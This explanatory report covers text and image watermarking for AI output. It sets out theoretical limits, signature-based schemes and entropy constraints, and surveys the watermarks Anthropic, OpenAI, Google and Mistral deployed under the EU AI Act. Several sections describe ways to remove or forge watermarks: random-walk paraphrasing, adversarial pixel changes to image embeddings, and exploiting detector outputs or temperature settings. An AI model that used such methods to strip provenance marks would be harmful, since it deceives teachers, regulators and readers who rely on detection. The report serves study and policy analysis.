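The attacker starts with a marked essay and replaces a few words at random, perhaps with suggestions from a small open model. If the essay is still good enough, they keep the change. Otherwise they undo it and try another. This process is a random walk, and it works much like shuffling a deck of cards until the order no longer depends on how the deck started. After enough changes, the essay is effectively a random good answer to the prompt, and no longer depends on the original essay or on the provider's key.

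The detector will flag such an essay only as often as it flags unmarked text. If its false positive rate is 0.1 percent, the attacker succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time. The provider can't solve this by making most good essays count as watermarked, because the detector would then flag most good essays written by people too.

The attacker never uses the detector or learns anything about the key, so the theorem also applies to secret-key watermarks. It even covers detectors that know the original prompt.

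The final essay doesn't have to mean the same as the original, because a student only needs one that would get the same grade. Someone who needs the exact wording of a contract clause can't use this attack, because few or no other texts would do. Zhang and colleagues accept that the attack fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but point out that a watermark is impossible in that case too.

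The attack was tested on three watermarks in text from Llama 2 7B. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for green lists and from 8.2 to 1.5 for a fixed green list. Both ended below 1.645, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5 percent. GPT-4 compared the edited texts with the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative numbers favor the original, and the edited texts scored −0.09 and −0.08. These quality ratings cover only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark, so they don't show how often it failed.

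The assumption about random changes is easier to question. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the theorem in terms of a random walk that settles into a single long-run distribution at each level of quality. Such a walk can take a very long time to settle, so the theorem gives no practical estimate of how much work it would take to remove the watermark from a particular essay. But an attacker may not need to go that far, because a watermark can become undetectable long before every trace of the original text is gone. Ordinary rephrasing by a small model removed most of the watermarks that Milis and colleagues tested.

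Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. A more capable model is a better judge of essays and can suggest better changes.

### The missing part for images

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, the follow-up paper by Fairoze et al., is about image watermarks that should survive ordinary changes to an image, but not necessarily deliberate removal. This is a more modest aim than a strong watermark.

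The design uses a neural network to compute an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for images that look alike. The provider signs the embedding, then hides the embedding and signature in the image with an existing robust watermark. Anyone can extract them, verify the signature and check that the signed embedding matches the image. Fairoze et al. prove that the watermark is public, robust and unforgeable if its parts are good enough.

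TrustMark, the paper's example of an image watermark, can hold at most about 200 bits, which is too few for a standard signature. At the usual level of security, signatures take between 384 and 3,072 bits depending on the method, and the embedding needs space as well. The paper describes this as solvable, for example by storing the data in an online database and hiding only a reference to it in the image. Detection would then fail whenever the database was offline.

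The embedding is the more serious problem. The tests measured how often a network scored a matching pair of images as more similar than a mismatched pair. The best version of a network called SSCD did so 98.6 percent of the time. When an attacker changed each color value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, this fell to 5.7 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the changes lowered the similarity scores of matching pairs and raised those of mismatched pairs.

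A forger could exploit this by copying the signature and embedding from a genuine image into an unrelated one, then adjusting the new image until its embedding matched the copied one. Every network the researchers tested was vulnerable, though the more accurate ones resisted somewhat better. They hope future networks that process images more as people do will remove this weakness.

The numbers don't apply to text, but a text watermark that relied on a neural network to compare meanings could have the same weakness. Lin and colleagues avoid it by using a property-preserving hash, for which they can prove that an attacker can't find misleading matches. However, their hash compares bits instead of meanings, so it treats a faithful paraphrase as a completely different text and negating a sentence by replacing one word with "not" as a tiny change.

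### How the results fit together

Unlike the impossibility theorem, the positive proofs assume a limit on how much an attacker can change the text. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark weak if it resists only specified edits, and their theorem does not rule out such watermarks. The table compares the strongest guarantees for each kind of change.

| Change to the text | Secret-key watermark | Public and unforgeable watermark |
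|---|---|---|
| Replacing some of the words | Can survive a fixed share of errors | Can survive a share that shrinks as blocks get longer |
| Inserting and deleting words throughout | Can survive if the text has very high entropy | No guarantee unless a long enough stretch stays free of them |
| Moving step by step to any equally good text | Fails if the attacker can judge quality and make suitable changes | Fails under the same assumptions |

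A watermark can be public, unforgeable and hard to remove at once in a limited sense. Current proofs show that a public watermark can survive a few replaced words in a long text where the model had plenty of choice in its wording. That could help a newspaper check a lightly corrected report, but it wouldn't stop a student from removing the watermark by having another chatbot rewrite an essay.

### How much choice real text offers

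A counting argument by Mazor and colleagues shows that low entropy limits every watermark. Suppose a model writes a list of 200 words, each equally likely to be "zero" or "one". An attacker can turn it into any one of more than half of all possible lists by changing at most 100 words. If the watermark survived every such change, the detector would have to flag more than half of all lists, including ones that people made by tossing coins.

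Mazor and colleagues also show that a robust watermark needs less entropy than earlier proofs required. Their scheme needs only a fixed share of the tokens to have one bit of entropy each, however large the vocabulary is. The watermark survives random replacement of just under half the tokens, under essentially the same cryptographic assumption that Christ and Gunn use.

The attacker can choose in advance what to replace each word with, such as a synonym, but not which words to replace. If the attacker can choose where to insert, delete and replace words, the proved limit falls to a very small share of the words. That proof also depends on a less established assumption from the code in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025).

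Ordinary text can fall outside some of these guarantees. The 200-token passage from the first section has 80 certain tokens and 120 even choices between two candidates. If the software gives each token a random bit, both candidates have the same bit in about 60 of those choices, so only the other 60 positions are sure to match the codeword. The remaining 140 match half the time, which leaves about 70 errors, or 35 percent, before anyone edits the text. That is already above the limit of a quarter that Alrabiah and colleagues proved for attackers who can query the detector.

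Even finding the watermark would be difficult. With 35 percent errors, a three-position parity check passes 51.35 percent of the time, so the passage would pass about 103 of 200 checks instead of the 100 expected by chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detector would need roughly 13,000 checks to detect half of such texts. Since a code has fewer checks than bits, the text would have to be at least 13,000 tokens long. A Gumbel-max detector usually recognizes the passage at 200 tokens.

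Assigning the bits more carefully would help. Christ and Gunn suggest basing them on how often the model uses each token, so that likely alternatives tend to have different bits. But Mazor and colleagues point out that this works only if the software can predict the model's choices well in advance.

Gumbel-max watermarks also depend on entropy, though less severely. A lower bound by Sander and colleagues implies that each bit of entropy raises the average score by at least 0.45 points. A 200-token text therefore needs about 105 bits, or half a bit per token, to reach the 0.1 percent threshold on average. A 2,000-token text needs about 315 bits, or a sixth of a bit per token.

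*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) gives a similar result for text in which the model nearly always chooses between one likely word and one less likely alternative. The length needed for detection is roughly inversely proportional to the alternative's probability. If that probability falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the text must be about nine times as long.

Measuring entropy one token at a time can make a text seem harder to watermark than it is. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) argues that a model with little choice at each word may still have several good ways to write the whole passage. In tests on two tightly constrained tasks, token-level watermarks became much harder to detect as text quality improved. Sequence-level watermarks did better on both tasks.

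## What providers have deployed and who may check it

In commercial chatbots, every text watermark whose method is public uses a secret key, much like the schemes in the first section. The table shows where four providers stood in early December 2026. Mistral is a French company that offers a chatbot app called Vibe and sells access to its models.

| Provider | Watermark | Text that carries it | Who can check |
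|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output of 19 Claude models, worldwide | Organizations and some business customers that Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; elsewhere only if an API customer turns it on | Researchers and expert organizations that OpenAI approves |
| Google | SynthID-Text | Most of its generated text | No public tool for text |
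| Mistral | Keyrings | Vibe by default; other services if the customer turns it on | A public verification page and API, perhaps only for files |

### A shelved watermark and a legal deadline

OpenAI had a text watermark at least two years before it gave one to users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024), the company confirmed in August 2024 that it had the watermark, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the detector. OpenAI said the detector worked well even after small changes to the text, but was "trivial" to get around by translating the text, having another model rewrite it, or inserting special characters and then deleting them.

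Companies now use text watermarks even though these weaknesses remain. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are doing so to comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated text so that machines can identify it. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this duty began on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2.

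The companies kept closely to those dates. Anthropic promised watermarks in every model it launched from August 2. ChatGPT had no text watermark in August, and its status in early November was "EU-first, rolling out", according to a Japanese firm's column (TIMEWELL, 2026). Mistral began marking its output on December 2, the last day of the transition period (KIberblick, *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben*, 2026).

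### Anthropic: marked everywhere, checked by application

Anthropic applies its watermark inside the model, so the text carries it whichever product it comes from, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A company that builds its own chatbot on Claude passes the watermark on to its users. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region".

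Anthropic warns that text from six of the older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings for how the model picks words. A developer might therefore avoid the watermark by changing one number, without a paraphrasing model or a detector. Entropy may be part of the reason. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words, and when it is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely one, which leaves very little choice for the watermark to use.

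Anthropic lets regulators, law enforcement agencies, news organizations, fact-checkers, schools and universities, independent researchers and civil society groups in the EU apply to use the detector. Some businesses also get access to check the marks on their own Claude output. The university from the earlier examples could apply, but a student it accused might not qualify. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

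Neither of Anthropic's two pages about the watermark gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. Tests of the public SynthID-Text code can't supply these rates, because the results depend on settings such as the number of tournament rounds, and Anthropic says only that it uses "a version" of the method.

### OpenAI: marked in Europe, optional elsewhere

Outside the EU, ChatGPT's text carries no watermark by default. API customers anywhere can turn one on for some models, and OpenAI is working with cloud companies to offer the same option. Abu-Fadel notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether textGrain will become the default worldwide.

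This makes it important to know where someone wrote a text. Suppose an American university gets access to OpenAI's detector and runs it on 10,000 essays. Many students may have used ChatGPT, but none of their essays carries a watermark. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detector would flag about 100 essays, all by mistake. A European university would have the same problem with essays from before October 2026. Neither university could discover the problem from the detector's results, which show only whether it found a watermark.

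OpenAI does publish error rates. Its detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages about psychology at a target false positive rate of 1 percent, and Rijo reports that the detection rate rises to about 95 percent at 400 tokens. If every passage had the same amount of entropy, it would rise to about 98 percent, because doubling the length of a text doubles the average extra score from the watermark but increases the random variation only by a factor of about 1.4.

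Some passages probably have too little entropy to carry much of a watermark at either length. OpenAI says detection rates are "substantially lower" where word choice is less flexible, and detection was worse for mathematics than for psychology. A university's detector is therefore likely to miss more chatbot essays in some departments than in others.

Editing matters even more, because changing a quarter of the words lowers OpenAI's detection rate to 17 percent. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a flag is still 17 times as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one, so it is some evidence of a watermark. But the detector misses about five out of six marked texts, so a negative result is very weak evidence that a text is unmarked.

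### Google: a public detector that doesn't take text

Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* says Google already embeds SynthID in most of the text it generates. But the detector website that Google opened to everyone in October doesn't check text. It accepts 20 file formats, of which 11 are for images, three for video and six for audio, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes the site as a way to identify content from Google's AI or from "tools from our industry partners". Simons says Apple is due to join those partners soon.

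The site shows one way a company might limit a public text detector. Users must sign in and can check only a limited number of files per day, and the terms ban bulk checks by software. The site gives a verdict instead of a score. For video and audio, it also shows which segments carry the watermark. A text detector that did this would help someone remove the watermark more than a plain verdict would, because it would show which paragraphs still carried it.

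Daily limits also protect images better than text. At 20 tests a day, the sensitivity attack on a million-pixel image could take more than a century, while someone who rephrases a short text may need only five tests.

Image watermarks also seem to survive editing much better. In DeepMind's own tests, a version of SynthID for outside partners recognized 99.72 percent of marked images after the most damaging alterations tested, at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. That figure may not apply to the public site, which gives no accuracy rates.

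OpenAI also treats text differently from other media. Its *Advancing content provenance* says that the company's public tool checks images and, since July 31, audio, and that developers can build these checks into their own software. Both companies are therefore willing to run public detectors and have decided against doing so only for text.

### Meta: a published method and a signed code

Meta has signed the EU's code of practice, which commits it to marking its output, and its researchers have published a suitable method, TextSeal. Neither fact establishes whether Meta's products use TextSeal or, if they do, who could check their text.

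TextSeal was designed to do more than label text. The paper reports that the watermark can pass from one model to another through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's output. A company could use this to find out whether a competitor had copied its model. It would then have a commercial reason to keep the detector private, because a competitor with access could filter out the marked texts before training.

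### Mistral: many secret keys

Mistral marks text from every language model in Vibe, including models from other companies. A positive result could therefore mean that another company's model wrote the text. KIberblick reports that Mistral leaves source code unmarked, citing European Commission guidelines that exempt it. According to *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata* (Williams, 2026), the watermark is off in Mistral's API and in Studio, its developer platform, unless a customer turns it on.

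Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* describes the Keyrings method, which uses Gumbel-max sampling. To vary the model's answers to repeated prompts, Mistral keeps several sets of keys, called keyrings, and picks one at random for each request. It tested up to 64 keyrings of eight keys each.

This variety makes detection harder, because the person running the detector doesn't know which keyring the model used. Testing all 64 gives more chances of a false positive, so keeping the overall rate at 0.1 percent requires a false positive rate of about one in 64,000 for each test. With the simple detector from the first section, this would raise the threshold for a 200-token text from 247 to about 264, and the example text that scored 260 would no longer count as marked.

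A better detector can make up for this. The simple detector gives every token the same weight, including those the model was certain to choose, which add random variation but no evidence. In the example, 80 of the 200 tokens were certain. If the detector could ignore them, the other 120 would have a total score of 180 on average. The chance that 120 unmarked tokens reach that total is about one in a million, compared with one in 20,000 when all 200 tokens count. The text would easily pass the stricter test.

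TextOrca, Mistral's detector, groups tokens by their probability and gives the groups different weights. When Mistral tried it on text marked with TextSeal, TextOrca found the watermark in more responses than TextSeal's own detector did. A provider could therefore improve its detector without changing its watermark, and the new detector would also work better on text already published.

### What the public can check at Mistral

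Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* announces a detection API and a public verification page. Williams describes the page as a tool for analyzing files, and Mistral says it doesn't keep them. If the page also accepts pasted text, Mistral is the only provider in the table whose text watermark anyone can check.

In that case, a page that shows only a verdict would be much safer than one that shows the p-value TextOrca calculates for the whole text. The experiments described earlier suggest that publishing the p-value would help attackers almost as much as publishing a score for every token. The page would also let researchers study how people use a public text detector, including how many try to get around it.

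### Comparing the published detection rates

In Mistral's tests, TextOrca detected 91 to 95 percent of marked 256-token responses at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. If 500 of the university's 10,000 essays were such texts, the detector would catch 455 to 475 of them and wrongly flag about 10 others. About 2 percent of its flags would be false, compared with 19 percent for textGrain in the earlier example.

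That comparison isn't fair to OpenAI, because the texts differ in length and the detectors have different false positive rates. A rough adjustment is possible if the scores follow a bell curve. A detector that catches 80 percent of 200-token texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent would catch about 53 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent, or about 69 percent at that lower rate if the texts had 256 tokens.

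Mistral's results are still better, but some of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of models and topics. OpenAI's figures are for passages about psychology, while Mistral's are for output from a model it calls ML4, presumably Mistral Large 4. A model's output is easier to watermark when its word choices are less predictable, whatever method the company uses.

Mistral also compared the methods directly. Keyrings detected more marked text than SynthID-Text, textGrain or TextSeal when each method was allowed the same loss of variety, measured by how much more alike the model's answers became. Holding this loss equal matters because a provider can always make a watermark easier to detect by reducing variety. Keyrings also did better on two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

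OpenAI likewise says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison. Each company found that its own watermark did best or tied for best, so an independent test would be more convincing. One should be possible soon, because Google has published its code, Mistral released an open-source watermarking tool in the summer, and OpenAI plans to release textGrain.

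These tests would show which method works best, but they wouldn't measure the watermarks in ChatGPT or Claude. Measuring those would require access to the companies' own detectors, and the outsiders best placed to do it are the researchers approved by OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the EU rules require

Article 50(2) requires generated text to be detectable, but it doesn't require that everyone be able to detect it. The code of practice, which the Commission published on June 10, 2026, adds some detail. Independent experts wrote it with input from more than 187 participants. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic says about 190 organizations have signed.

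The Commission says the code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act. Companies that sign it can show more simply that they comply, and regulators will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign still have to mark their text.

Signatories to the code must mark texts of more than 200 tokens. According to Delbianco and colleagues, the code also requires signatories to let at least verified experts with a legitimate need use their detectors. Anthropic and OpenAI designed their application procedures to meet this requirement, but both companies could open their detectors to everyone and still comply.

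The code also requires providers' terms of service to forbid users from removing the watermark, according to ArentFox Schiff. This could discourage some businesses from removing it, but a provider would usually find it hard to prove that a customer had done so, since its detector would find nothing after a successful removal. The terms also don't bind someone without an account who copies marked text from a website.

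Marking methods are supposed to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible". For text, interoperability is probably the furthest from being met. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral use three different methods and separate keys. Hugging Face explains that models can share a SynthID-Text watermark and detector if they use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Competing companies usually have their own tokenizers, so a common website that passes texts to each company's detector looks more practical than a shared detector.

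California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, is stricter about access but leaves out text. It requires large providers to offer the public a free tool for checking whether their systems produced an image, video or audio recording. Google and OpenAI have opened their detectors for just these kinds of media. The law may be part of the reason, but the better accuracy of image watermarks would also explain it.

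The Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, so a requirement for public text detectors might not come before mid-2028 unless the first review is early.

### Why no provider uses a public checking key

Companies have explained why they restrict their detectors, but those explanations don't cover why they chose secret-key watermarks. Their reasons for not using public checking keys have to be partly inferred from what they say they wanted and what researchers have measured.

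Length is probably the biggest obstacle. The shortest signature that Fairoze and colleagues tested takes about 1,000 tokens, while the code of practice applies to anything over 200. A provider that relied on such signatures would leave most ordinary chatbot answers unmarked and fail to meet its commitments. Both numbers are documented, and it is fairly safe to infer that they influenced the companies' decisions.

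The Act asks for marks that are robust as far as technically feasible, and changing a few words can destroy a signature. A detection rate of 17 percent after heavy editing is poor, but a signature would almost never survive it. A regulator could reasonably ask why a provider had chosen signatures, the more fragile method.

The companies say they care about the cost of running the watermark. Anthropic says its watermark needs no extra tokens and has a negligible effect on speed, and Mistral says it designed its tool to add as little delay as possible. When each block hides two bits, the signature scheme requires the model to draft about four times as much text as it keeps. That would be a large expense for a company with millions of users. But no company has published an estimate of this expense, and better engineering might reduce it.

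Companies also had little time, since new models had to comply 53 days after the Commission published the final code, though drafting had begun in September 2025. SynthID-Text was ready by then, and Google had tried it on about 20 million Gemini responses. Fairoze and colleagues have published their full code, but they tested each setting on only 250 texts, and DHMark still lacks the public test it needs. Choosing either of these two schemes would have been risky, although this too is an inference from the dates.

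Signatures hidden in the wording are best suited to long reports that nobody will edit, but signed metadata already covers part of that use. A company that publishes its report as a PDF can attach signed metadata that anyone can verify, as Mistral does for PDFs, images and audio files. That signature covers the whole file and doesn't affect the wording. A signature hidden in the wording would help only when someone copies the text out of the file, and it would survive only if they copied a long passage exactly.

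The EU rules don't require public keys. Such a requirement would currently make little difference for short texts, because no tested scheme could meet it and still resist both forgery and ordinary editing. The technology is closer to being usable for long documents. A provider could hide both a signature and an ordinary watermark in a 3,000-token report, but each would be weaker because they would rely on the same word choices. Companies have little reason to accept this weakening while they are required to give access only to approved experts.
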